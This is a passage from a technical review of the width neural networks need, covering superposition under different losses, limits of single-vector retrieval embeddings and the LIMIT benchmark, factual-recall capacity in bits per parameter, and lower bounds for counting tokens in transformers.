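Mixing in the target could help because neurons that serve several features inevitably mix them. This is normally an error, but part of it becomes correct if the target also contains mixing. The trained weights fit this explanation, since their combined effect correlates strongly with the entries of M. But the explanation is incomplete, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues derived from M alone had a lower error than the naive solution but a higher error than the trained network. They also did not calculate how well a naive solution could do when the target includes mixing, so the size of the original advantage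 is uncertain. The result for M = 0 avoids this problem and is the best evidence against the original interpretation.

### Changing the loss

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained networks to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of the average square. Suppose one network makes an error of 1 on half the features and none on the rest, while another makes an error of 0.7 on all of them. Their average squared errors are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.49, but their average fourth powers are 0.50 and 0.24. The new loss therefore favours networks that handle all the features moderately well.

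The network again had 100 inputs and 50 neurons, with two features active on average. It learned half the features and ignored the rest when trained on squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly it learned the features by dividing the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half share the same error. It was 0.999 with squared error, and between 0.028 and 0.046 with the five larger exponents they tried, from 2.5 to 8. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's. Adding a constant guess for the ignored features reduced this only to 26 times.

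The network's weights show that each feature activates a set of five to seven neurons, and that each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons switched the output to the second feature in every case, so the choice of neurons identifies the feature.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then built networks by giving each feature a set of five neurons and choosing the sets to overlap as little as possible. These networks have only three adjustable numbers: an input weight for neurons in a feature's set, another for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The best design had a loss only 1.12 times that of the trained network. Shared weights for this task therefore exist independently of any training run, and it hardly matters which sets training chose.

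Gibson (2026), in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, found a similar code in a related task, training a ReLU network only to identify which inputs are active. The network's solution resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that marks each member of a set by switching on several shared bits. A Bloom filter never misses a member but sometimes identifies a non-member as a member.

The new result does not contradict the finding by Bhagat and colleagues, because the two losses weigh small errors differently. The shared solution is approximate: when a single feature is active, its output is about 81% of the correct value, and some of its activity leaks into the outputs of features that are off. A leak of 0.1 adds 0.01 to a squared error but only 0.0001 to a fourth-power error. With about 98 features off at any time, small leaks can add up to a large squared error while barely affecting the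 new loss. So 50 neurons can compute 100 ReLU functions if small errors everywhere are acceptable, but the networks trained on squared error provide no evidence that sharing neurons lowers that error.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a larger network, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, and its errors were again fairly even (a ratio of 0.06). They did not check whether this network uses the same kind of code as the smaller one. Both sizes have two features per neuron, so these experiments do not show how quickly the errors would grow with ten or a hundred features per neuron.

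## Lookup tasks: retrieving documents and recalling facts

A search engine picks a few documents out of thousands or millions, and a language model recalling a fact picks one name out of all the names it has learned. Researchers have estimated how much width each task needs, but in both cases the first estimate changed greatly when someone reconsidered which numbers to count.

### One vector per document

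Many search systems store each document as a single list of d numbers, called its embedding. A neural network called the query encoder turns each query into an embedding of the same length. The system returns the k documents whose embeddings have the largest dot products with the query's embedding.

A user searching n documents might want any of the C(n, k) possible sets of k documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argue that the embedding width d limits how many of these sets a system can return. They expect the limit to matter more as queries become more complex, because a user can request any two unrelated documents in one query by using the word "or".

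Weller and colleagues' first version of the argument used sign-rank. It starts with a table that has one row per query and one column per document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it is not. The table's sign-rank is the lowest rank of any table of real numbers with the same signs. Scores computed from d-dimensional embeddings form a table of rank at most d. They prove that the embedding dimension needed to score every relevant document above every irrelevant one for each query is either the sign-rank or one less.

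Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that the sign-rank of a table with a row for every set of k documents depends only on k. Adding documents therefore doesn't keep raising the sign-rank, even though it adds many rows. For k = 2, a table for 100 documents has 4,950 rows.

### Four dimensions for any number of documents

To see why, number the documents from 1 to n and give document j the embedding (j, j², …, j²ᵏ). These points lie on the moment curve in 2k dimensions. For k = 2, suppose a query should return documents 3 and 7. The polynomial

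−(x − 3)²(x − 7)² = −x⁴ + 20x³ − 142x² + 420x − 441

is zero at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. Use its coefficients as the query vector, (420, −142, 20, −1). The dot product with document j is then the value of the polynomial at j, plus 441. Documents 3 and 7 score 441, documents 4 and 6 score 432, and all the others score less.

The same recipe works for any set of k documents, since one squared factor per document gives a polynomial of degree 2k. So 2k dimensions are enough to return every such set, however many documents there are. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier lower bound on sign-rank showing that 2k dimensions are also necessary once n is at least 3k + 1. With one more dimension, the system can use zero as a fixed cutoff for relevance. It can then rescale every vector to length one, as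 most retrieval models do, because rescaling never changes a score's sign.

The weakness of this solution, as with the tokens on a circle, is its small margin. To return documents 98 and 100 from a collection of 100, the system has to score them 1 point above document 99, in a sum whose largest term is about 576 million. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would lose the difference. After the vectors are rescaled to length one, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee for 100 documents is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it shrinks with the fourth power of the number of documents.

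### A bound that assumes a margin

In the revised version of their paper, Weller and colleagues moved the sign-rank argument to an appendix and replaced it with a bound that requires a margin. All vectors have length one. For every set of k documents there must be a query that scores each document in the set at least 2γ above each document outside it. The proof counts how many such queries fit:

1. Take two different sets S and T, a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. The query for S, u_S, scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T, u_T, scores j at least 2γ above i.
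2. Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ, where vᵢ and vⱼ are the document embeddings.
3. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so vᵢ − vⱼ has length at most 2. The two queries must therefore be at least 2γ apart.
4. Balls of radius γ around all the queries do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ balls.

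The number of sets therefore cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, which gives

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

This is the limit on distinguishable messages that Shi and colleagues describe, applied to query vectors.

Weller and colleagues set γ to 0.1, which they consider roughly standard for existing models. For 100 documents and k = 2, the bound is ln 4,950 / ln 11 ≈ 3.5, so at least 4 dimensions are needed. For a million documents, the bound rises to 12 dimensions at k = 2 and 425 at k = 100.

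The new bound is sometimes weaker than the old sign-rank bound. For 100 documents and k = 2, the sign-rank bound already requires 4 dimensions without any margin. For k = 10, it requires 20, while the new bound requires 13. The margin matters only when the collection is much larger than the set to be returned.

At large k, the problem is instead that the bound assumes an impossible margin. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when n is much larger than k, the best margin for all sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k), however wide the embeddings are. A query's score gap cannot exceed the distance between the average of the k chosen vectors and the average of the rest, and for a typical set that distance is at most about 1/√k. At k = 100, the best margin is about 0.05, so no embedding of any width can reach the margin of 0.1 assumed in the 425-dimension figure.

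A more useful target is a margin of order 1/√k, which is close to the best possible. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a width of order k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for this margin. The same formula gives the width for recovering k active features with a sparse search, and the proofs share some tools.

The proof that this width is enough starts with n perpendicular document vectors, for which a query can be the sum of the k relevant vectors. It then projects the documents at random into fewer dimensions. A query with margin m exists exactly when every weighted average of the document vectors, with the irrelevant ones reversed, has length at least m, so the projection only has to preserve the lengths of these averages. Averages of about k vectors approximate all the others, and a random projection into about k log n dimensions preserves the lengths of all of them at once. The calculation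 doesn't depend on the number of queries, which may be far larger than the number of documents.

The constants are unknown, so the formula does not give the number of dimensions a particular system needs. But it does explain how embeddings with about a thousand dimensions can be enough to search billions of documents. Making the collection a thousand times larger adds only a fixed number of dimensions for each document returned.

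### Optimising the vectors directly

Weller and colleagues also measured how much width an optimiser needs. They gave every document and every query its own freely adjustable vector, with no text and no encoder, and trained the vectors on the same pairs they would be tested on. For each width, they added documents one at a time until training could no longer get every pair right. For k = 2, the number of documents at which this happened closely followed the curve

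n = −10.53 + 4.03d + 0.052d² + 0.0037d³.

Representing all pairs from a collection of 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, over four times the bound. Weller and colleagues extrapolate the curve far beyond the small sizes they tested, which gives limits of 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. They conclude that even the widest embeddings in use cannot represent all pairs of documents at web scale.

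That conclusion does not follow, because the failure was in training rather than in what the vectors can represent. The experiment used the InfoNCE loss, which applies a softmax to a query's scores over all documents and rewards placing probability on the relevant ones. Bangachev and colleagues repeated it with both InfoNCE and the sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate classification, relevant or not. With InfoNCE, the required width again grew with the number of documents, roughly as its cube root. With the sigmoid loss, it stayed close to 5 for almost any number of documents, and the margins at a given width were larger.

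The critical width for 100 documents is 18 under one training recipe, but the sigmoid loss lowers it to about the theoretical minimum. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that this is because the best solutions under the sigmoid loss are exactly the embeddings with a positive margin, which is not true of InfoNCE. The advantage may not carry over to real search engines. Weller and colleagues note that text retrieval researchers rarely use the sigmoid loss because it performs worse there.

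### The LIMIT benchmark

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a fictional person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Exactly two documents are relevant to each query. All the relevant documents come from a group of 46, which form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair in the group.

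Existing models with one vector per document did badly. The usual measure is recall@100, the share of relevant documents that appear among the first 100 results. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, the best of these models reached 19% with 4,096 dimensions, and Google's Gemini Embeddings reached about 10%. BM25, a keyword-matching method from the 1990s, reached nearly 90%.

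A smaller version has only the 46 relevant documents. E5-Mistral 7B put 30% of the right documents in the first two places using all 4,096 of its dimensions, and 8% using the first 32. Random guessing would give 4%. All the models did better with more dimensions, which Weller and colleagues take as evidence that width is the limiting factor. But cutting off the end of a trained embedding removes the information stored there, so the result doesn't show how well a model could do if it were trained with only 32 dimensions from the start.

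Other evidence in the same paper suggests that width does not explain the failures. Twelve dimensions were enough for the 46 documents when the vectors were optimised freely. When Weller and colleagues trained a text model on the test queries themselves, 32 dimensions were enough to put 98% of the relevant documents in the top ten. They acknowledge that because much wider models fail on the small version, those models seem to have weaknesses other than width.

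The simplest dimension count leads to the same conclusion. The LIMIT dataset has 1,850 different things a person can like. A model with 4,096 dimensions could give each thing its own perpendicular direction, embed each person's document as the sum of the directions for the things they like, and embed a query about one thing as that thing's direction. Every relevant document would then score 1 and every other document 0, and the method would work for any new combination of likes. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a width equal to the number of attributes is always enough for this kind of dataset.

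Even 1,024 dimensions would be enough for a recall@100 of around 95%, by a normal approximation. With random directions and 48 likes per person, the score of an irrelevant document would typically differ from 0 by √(48/1,024) ≈ 0.22, while a relevant one would score about 1. Real models with up to four times as many dimensions stay below 20%, so their low recall must come from how their encoders use the space.

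### What makes the models fail

S and colleagues tested several explanations. Many attributes in LIMIT consist of several tokens or resemble each other, such as "iced tea" and "black tea". Replacing them with dissimilar single-token words raised the recall@10 of a small Qwen3 embedding model only from 1% to 3%. The unusual form of the documents mattered more, since few training texts are long lists of unrelated likes. After extra training on part of LIMIT, the same model reached 40% recall@10 on the remaining queries.

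This seems to contradict Weller and colleagues, who found that training on similar examples raised recall@10 to 2.8% at most and concluded that unfamiliar text was not the cause. The way the data were split explains much of the difference. S and colleagues divided the queries at random, so the same 46 people were the right answers in both training and testing. Their model had a recall@50 of 100%, which suggests it had learned to rank those 46 people first. Picking 10 of them at random would give a recall@10 of 22%.

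The remaining improvement is real. Another of their models, trained on queries that name two attributes, reached a recall@10 of 57% but a recall@50 of only 86%, so it cannot simply have learned a list of 46 names. But training on LIMIT also damaged the models' other abilities, and recall@100 on MS MARCO, a standard set of web searches, fell from 63% to 38%.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept a model's document embeddings fixed and searched for the vector for each query that would best rank the relevant documents first. The recall they achieved is a lower bound on what those embeddings allow. Across 20 datasets from LIMIT and two benchmarks of real-world retrieval tasks, it was almost always above 95%, even for an old, small model with 768 dimensions. The main exception was a dataset in which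 a typical query has more than 500 relevant documents.

The models' own query encoders did far worse, rarely exceeding 50% and often staying below 25%. After extra training on BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, a model with 2,560 dimensions had a recall of 98% on the training queries and 25% on new ones. On LIMIT, the same model learned the training queries perfectly but scored 6.8% on new ones, not much better than the 4.3% expected from guessing among the 46 people.

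These measurements show that good query vectors exist for the documents as they are, but not that a network could compute those vectors from the text of a query, because Wikum and colleagues used the right answers to find them. They also constructed an artificial task to show that learning can be the obstacle even when a suitable network exists. In this task, each bit of the right document's code is the parity of a hidden selection of words in the query. A small ReLU network can compute the code, but a learning algorithm that uses only averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to do better than chance. Gradient descent is an algorithm of this kind under certain conditions. An algorithm that examines individual examples can solve the task quickly with linear algebra, so the difficulty comes from the method of learning.

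Models that keep a separate vector for every token do much better on LIMIT. They match each query token with the most similar document token and add up the similarities. In experiments by Wikum and colleagues, one such model reached 99.8% on new queries after extra training. It uses 128 dimensions per token, so a 100-token document takes 12,800 numbers, more than any single-vector model uses. But 4,096 numbers are enough for LIMIT, so the model's success more likely comes from comparing words directly.

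### Where width does matter for retrieval

Some evidence suggests that width matters in practice. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) manually analyzed 500 failed product searches and attributed 40% of them to embeddings with too few dimensions. When the researchers shortened the embeddings, easy queries needed only 32 dimensions and hard ones needed 256. This again tests truncated vectors, so the result depends on how training spread information over the dimensions. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) avoids that problem by treating embedding size as a controlled variable, including sizes larger than the encoder's own width. It fits a formula that predicts trained models' performance from embedding size and model size, but the formula does not give the minimum number of dimensions needed to represent the data.

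Some tasks have no narrow embedding. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) construct a family of queries and documents for which single vectors need exponentially many dimensions to rank the relevant documents first, while a moderate number of vectors per document is enough. The moment curve shows that 2k dimensions are enough whenever each query has at most k relevant documents, so some queries in this family must have exponentially many relevant documents. LIMIT, by contrast, has only two per query.

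### Bits per parameter

The capacity to memorise facts is usually measured in bits of information. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, review two well-known estimates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained several kinds of transformer on artificial biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues used random sequences and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. If these rates hold at every model size, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the information in the facts.

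Basareh and colleagues asked how narrow a transformer can be and still memorise N facts. Each fact links a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". Their main datasets have n subjects and three relations, so N = 3n, and each fact's object is a random choice from the same n entities. Given the subject and relation, the network must give the highest score to the right object. Because the objects are random, the network can't infer them and has to memorise them.

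The largest dataset has 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. A random choice among 16,640 objects carries about 14 bits, so the facts contain about 700,000 bits. A one-layer transformer of width d has about 12d² parameters outside its embedding table. If those parameters held 2 bits each and the table held nothing, the network would need a width of about 170. Basareh and colleagues found that a width of 19 was enough.

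### Finding the narrowest network

The search used a one-layer version of GPT-2 with a single attention head. A training run counted as a success if the network got every fact right for 50 steps in a row within 40,000 steps. The researchers started at width 32 and halved it until training failed, then found the critical width by binary search. They did this for three random seeds and many combinations of training settings. An automatic search chose the settings, with 60 trials for each of two schedules for lowering the learning rate.

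Across 11 datasets, from 45 facts to 49,920, the average critical width rose from 3.3 to 19. Basareh and colleagues then fitted several curves and tested each by comparing its errors with the scatter between random seeds. A p-value below 0.05 means that the curve misses the data by more than the scatter can explain:

| Form | Best fit for the width | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm with an offset | 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09 | 0.67 |
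| Plain logarithm | 2.17 ln N − 5.39 | 0.0009 |
| Power law | 1.38 N^0.259 | 0.00003 |
| Straight line | 0.000483 N + 6.30 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Only the logarithm with an offset survived. By this formula, doubling a large number of facts adds about two dimensions.

The evidence against a power law comes from the largest datasets. With at most 6,240 facts, the test did not reject a power law (p = 0.23). The researchers also considered only curves that give a positive width for every N, which excludes power laws with a constant subtracted. As a check, they ran the search in reverse, looking for the largest dataset each width could hold. The logarithm with an offset was again the only form to pass, though by a smaller margin (p = 0.085).

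The result also depends on careful training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the critical width grew roughly as N^0.75, which is much worse. Training on random samples of the facts instead of the full set also raised the critical width, because an unlucky sample could undo much of the progress. The widths in the table are therefore specific to a particular training recipe. In exact arithmetic, far narrower networks could do the task, since two dimensions are enough to rank any object first.

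Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar result in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They prove that a one-layer transformer can memorise random facts with a width of order R log N, where R is the number of relations. In their construction, each subject's embedding is a sum of vectors representing its attributes, such as a birthplace and a profession, and a small MLP uses the relation to select the right attribute. They found the same structure in trained networks, and a logarithmic curve fitted the smallest width that reached 95% accuracy. According to Basareh and colleagues, Ravfogel's team did not test that curve against other forms.

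### Counting the embedding table

In this construction, the facts about a subject are stored in the subject's own row of the embedding table. The table has a row for every entity, so it grows along with the number of facts even if the width hardly changes. Basareh and colleagues' parameter counts show how large the effect is:

| Facts | Critical width | Share of parameters in the table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter overall |
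|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

A 32-bit number cannot hold 152 bits, so most of the information in the largest network must be in the table. With 1,560 or more facts, the networks hold about 2 bits per parameter, counting all parameters, which is consistent with the estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li.

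A constant number of bits per parameter in fact implies a logarithmic width. Each entity is the subject of three facts, and each fact takes log₂ n bits. If nearly all the parameters are in the table, a row of d numbers has to hold 3 log₂ n bits. At 2.2 bits per number, this gives

d ≈ 3 log₂ n / 2.2,

or 19 for 16,640 entities. So the total number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the information in the facts, while the width grows only as the logarithm of their number. Both descriptions fit the same networks.

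Another of their experiments offers a check on this account. It kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, the critical width was 6. With 96 entities and 96 relations, it was 45, because the table had far fewer rows and each had to hold much more. The width rose more than sevenfold, but the bits per parameter fell only from about 2.2 to 1.8.

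The bit count also helps explain an experiment on depth. At a fixed width of 8, a one-layer network memorised 730 facts and a 16-layer network memorised 4,850, less than seven times as many. But the layers are only part of the network, so the total number of parameters grew only about ninefold. Each fact also carries more information when there are more objects to choose from, so the total number of bits grew about ninefold too. At every depth tested, the networks held between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter.

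Capacity is not always two bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo-3, a newer design, which memorised 6,240 facts at width 6, whereas GPT-2 needed a width of about 14. OLMo-3's result is equivalent to about 5.3 bits per parameter if the network uses the same table for input and output, or about 2.7 if it has separate tables. Facts that follow from other facts also take less capacity to store. When every relation was symmetric, so that half of the facts implied the other half, the critical width was lower than for random facts.

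In theory, a network could store far more in each parameter. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that about √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 49,920 facts, 223 parameters would store 700,000 bits, or more than 3,000 bits per parameter. Suitable weights exist in exact arithmetic, but ordinary computers lack the precision to use them.

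Logarithmic width therefore applies to networks whose table grows with the number of entities. Language models usually have a fixed vocabulary and spell most names with several tokens, so they cannot give each new entity its own row. If they also store about 2 bits per parameter, additional facts have to go into the attention and MLP layers, whose size grows as d² at a fixed depth. Ten times as many facts would then take about three times the width, instead of the six or seven extra dimensions the logarithmic formula predicts.

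## Counting tokens: is width equal to vocabulary size a real threshold?

Counting how often a token occurs is a simple enough task that we can account for all the width a network needs to do it. Researchers have proved bounds for this task, written solutions by hand, and trained networks on it. The network reads a sequence of n tokens from a vocabulary of m and must output how many times the last token, called the query, appears. For the sequence a a b b a c c d a, the answer is 4.

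The crude budget gives each token's count its own dimension, so the width d must be at least the vocabulary size m. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that this is a real threshold between transformers that can count and those that cannot. But the task requires only one count, that of the query token. A network might need only a code for the query, which takes about log₂ m yes-or-no features, and one number for the answer. For a vocabulary of 512 tokens, that is 10 dimensions, compared with 512 under the crude budget.

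### Keeping a histogram

The wide solution gives each token an embedding of length one, perpendicular to all the others, and attention weights all positions equally. The average of the embeddings is then a histogram of each token's share of the sequence. In the example, the shares are 4/9 for a, 2/9 for b, 2/9 for c and 1/9 for d.

The MLP then has to pick out the query's entry. With a single attention head, Yehudai and colleagues keep the histogram and the query in separate dimensions, which takes a width of 2m. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, need only m, because they let the residual stream add the query's embedding to the histogram:

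1. The entry for a rises by 1, from 4/9 to 13/9. The other entries stay the same.
2. The MLP has one neuron per token. Each neuron reads its token's entry, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The neuron for a outputs 4/9 and all the others output 0.
3. Multiplying by the sequence length, 9, gives 4.

This works for only one sequence length. Writing the sequence twice doubles every count but leaves the average the same. Yehudai and colleagues point out that an attention layer with no information about position can therefore compute proportions but cannot count when the length varies. Either a positional embedding that marks the last token or a special token that appears once at the start removes the problem.

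### When the tokens overlap

If the vocabulary is larger than the width, some directions overlap and other tokens disturb the query's entry. For m ≥ 2d, the Welch bound guarantees that some pair of tokens overlaps by at least 1/√(2d − 1). Yehudai and colleagues consider a sequence in which half the tokens are the query and half are the other member of that pair. The histogram solution then has an error of at least

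n / (2√(2d − 1)).

The stated lower bound on the error, 0.25√n, comes from setting the number of tokens, n, equal to the width, d. At a fixed width, the bound grows in proportion to n, which is faster than √n. For d = 64, the error is at least 4.4 with 100 tokens and 8.9 with 200.

That sequence is a bad case for one design. With random directions and no repeats among the other tokens, the typical error is only about √(n/d). For 100 tokens and 64 dimensions, this is 1.25, which is still too large because the count must be within 1/2 of the right answer.

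Counting tolerates more overlap between tokens when sequences are shorter. Suppose no two tokens overlap by more than ε and the query appears k times in a sequence of n tokens. The other n − k tokens can shift the reading by at most ε(n − k) in either direction. Behrens and colleagues show that neighbouring counts stay distinct if ε is below 1/(2n − 3), as long as the sequence contains at least two different tokens. For sequences of ten tokens, this limit is 1/17. With a vocabulary of 32, the Welch bound then requires at least 29 dimensions, only three fewer than if no overlap were allowed.

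The saving is much larger if attention weights each token by its dot product with the query, without a softmax. An overlap then enters the result twice, once in the attention weight and once when the MLP reads the entry, so an overlap of 1/3 contributes only 1/9. The tolerance rises to 1/√(n − 1), and the Welch bound requires only

d ≥ m(n − 1) / (m + n − 2).

For m = 32 and n = 10, this gives 7.2, so the width must be at least 8 (the paper gives 7). Directions that reach the Welch bound do not exist for every combination of m and d. The narrowest network of this kind that Behrens and colleagues built by hand has width 12.

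The formula treats vocabulary size and sequence length almost symmetrically, and its value is always below both m and n − 1. For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, it gives a width of 84. Large vocabularies need somewhat more width than this because they cannot reach the Welch bound. Nothing in the formula changes abruptly at d = m.

### Attending only to copies of the query

Yehudai and colleagues also describe a solution that never builds a histogram. They call it CountAttend:

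1. The query gives a high attention score to its own copies and lower scores to all other tokens. After the softmax, each of its c copies has a weight of about 1/c, and the other tokens have almost none.
2. One extra dimension is 1 at the last position and 0 everywhere else. The weighted average in that dimension is therefore 1/c.
3. The MLP computes 1/x to turn 1/c into c.

To see how much width this takes, let J be the largest overlap between two tokens and let the attention score be S times the dot product. The query's copies score S and the others score at most SJ. Relative to one copy, all the other tokens together add at most n·exp(−S(1 − J)) to the softmax's denominator. This stays below 1/2 if

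S ≥ ln(2n) / (1 − J).

For 200 tokens and overlaps of up to 1/2, S has to be about 12. A width of order log m is enough for counting, because random directions can keep their overlaps below 1/2 at that width.

In exact arithmetic, three dimensions would be enough, with two for placing tokens on a circle and one for the position marker. But neighbours on a circle of 512 tokens overlap so much that S would have to be about 80,000, and even then the scores of the query and its neighbour would differ by only 6. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent that difference, but bfloat16 can't, because it represents numbers of that size in steps of 512.

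Yehudai and colleagues keep the width low by using a larger MLP, with four neurons for each possible count, or 4n in total. Their proof that the number of neurons in a single hidden layer must grow in proportion to n contains an error. A hidden layer of ReLU neurons produces a function made of straight pieces, with at most one bend per neuron. The proof relies on the claim that no straight piece can stay within 1/2 of the curve 1/x over a range of three counts. This is true for the smallest counts but false from 7 to 10, for example.

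The correct growth rate for the number of neurons is √n. A straight line between the points for counts b and a, with a larger than b, rises above the curve by at most (√a − √b)². If we lower the line by 1/2, it stays within 1/2 of the curve as long as √a − √b is at most 1. The bends can therefore be near the counts 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Counting up to 100 takes about ten neurons instead of 400, and up to a million takes about a thousand. A fixed MLP of this kind still fails on long enough sequences, but only at much greater lengths than the paper suggests.

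Behrens and colleagues' networks avoid the inversion by giving each possible count its own score and outputting the count with the highest score. Each score can be a straight-line function of the same number, with slopes and offsets chosen so that each count's score is highest in its own interval. One hidden neuron is then enough, although the output matrix needs a row for every possible count.

They call this approach relation-based counting, because attention compares tokens with each other, and they call the histogram approach inventory-based counting. With a softmax, relation-based counting needs a start token, because attention weights always add up to one and a component shared by all tokens therefore has the same total whatever the count. The start token has its own component, and its share of the attention falls as the query token appears more often.

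Their hand-coded network of this type represents each token in binary. For 32 tokens, it uses six dimensions for the binary code and two more for the counting mechanism, eight in total. (The paper has 7, again one less than its formula gives.) They also coded a version with a width of only 4, which needs larger attention scores and more precise arithmetic. Both have a single layer, so even one-layer transformers can count at widths well below m.

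### A bound for deeper networks

In a revision from February 2026, Yehudai and colleagues added a lower bound on the error that applies to transformers of any depth. Let R be the length of the longest token embedding. The network's sensitivity is the most its output can change for each unit of change in an embedding. The proof has four steps:

1. Consider sequences that contain N copies of one token followed by a query. The right answer is N if the query is the same token and 0 if it is different.
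2. Averaging N identical vectors gives the same vector, so N copies have no more influence than one. If we replace the repeated token by another token, the output changes by at most the sensitivity times the distance between their embeddings.
3. By the same ball-packing argument that Weller and colleagues applied to query vectors, the two closest embeddings are at most 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1) apart.
4. Use these two tokens in the sequences. The right answers differ by N but the outputs may differ by much less, so the network makes an error of at least half the shortfall on one of the two sequences.

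If C is the sensitivity times R, the result is

error ≥ N/2 − C / (m^(1/d) − 1).

The bound is strong when m^(1/d) is large, because the subtracted term is then small. The paper's discussion mistakenly reverses this relationship. For a vocabulary of 512, the largest in the paper's training experiments, m^(1/d) is 1.48 at d = 16, which gives a bound of N/2 − 2.1C, and 1.10 at d = 64, which gives N/2 − 9.8C. With N = 100, the bound guarantees an error only if C is below about 24 at d = 16, or about 5 at d = 64.

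Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't depend on vocabulary size unless the vocabulary has more than 2ᵈ tokens. Two embeddings of length at most R are never more than 2R apart, so the third step adds information only if m^(1/d) is above 2. This requires more than 65,536 tokens at a width of 16 and more than about 18 billion billion at a width of 64, so the bound cannot explain why networks with these widths fail at 512 tokens.

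The quantity m^(1/d) also has no special value when the width d equals the vocabulary size m. At a width of 64, it is 1.07 for 64 tokens and 1.10 for 512. Language models are even further from the range where the bound matters. According to *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026), their widths are around 1,000 to 10,000 and their vocabularies around 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, so m^(1/d) is at most about 1.01.

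### The most frequent token

Yehudai and colleagues found a stronger limit for a harder task, in which the network must output the count of the most frequent token. The proof uses set disjointness, a standard communication problem. Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits and want to know whether they both have a 1 in the same position. Yao proved in 1979 that any deterministic method requires them to exchange at least n bits in the worst case.

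A one-layer transformer that finds the highest count would give them a way to solve this problem:

1. For each position j, Alice writes the token sⱼ if her bit is 1 and yⱼ if it is 0. Bob writes sⱼ if his bit is 1 and zⱼ if it is 0. With the strings 101 and 001, Alice writes s₁ y₂ s₃ and Bob writes z₁ z₂ s₃.
2. They join the two halves and add a fixed query token at the end. If both have a 1 in the same position, some token appears twice. Otherwise every token appears once.
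3. They calculate the attention output at the query together. Alice sends Bob her part of the softmax's denominator for each head, and Bob sends back the total.
4. Alice sends her part of the weighted average for each head, which is a list of d numbers. Bob adds his own part and runs the MLP, which can be as large as he likes.

They exchange about d × h × p bits, where h is the number of heads and p is the number of bits per number. This product must therefore be at least of order n. The construction needs about 3n different tokens, so a smaller vocabulary requires shorter strings, and the general bound is of order min(m, n).

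Vocabulary size does set a lower bound on the width here, but a much weaker one than d ≥ m. With one head and 16-bit numbers, strings of 100 bits require a width of at least 5. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows strings of about 33,000 bits, which require a width of at least about 2,100. The histogram solution has a width of m and needs numbers with only about log n bits. Finding the largest of the histogram's m entries takes on the order of m² neurons in one hidden layer, or fewer in a deeper MLP.

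The argument stops working at two layers. In a one-layer network, the query's output depends on Alice's tokens only through one sum per head, which she can send using few bits. In a two-layer network, the second layer averages vectors that the first layer computed at every position, and each of these can depend on both halves of the sequence. Alice and Bob would have to exchange sums for all 2n positions, so the number of bits would grow with n at any width. Yao's limit would no longer imply that the width must grow.

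Two layers also make a narrow solution possible. Yehudai and colleagues suggest using the first layer to count each token and the second to attend to the highest count. A width of order log m is enough if the first layer counts by comparing tokens and the input includes a start token, which allows the count to be recovered at every position. When each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, earlier copies of a token have counts that are too low, but the last copy has the right one, so the maximum is still correct.

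For deeper networks, the revised paper gives only another sensitivity bound, which compares a sequence of n copies of one token with a sequence split equally between that token and its nearest neighbour. For 50 tokens, a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 16, the sensitivity times R must be at least 1.2, which is a very weak requirement.

### What trained networks do

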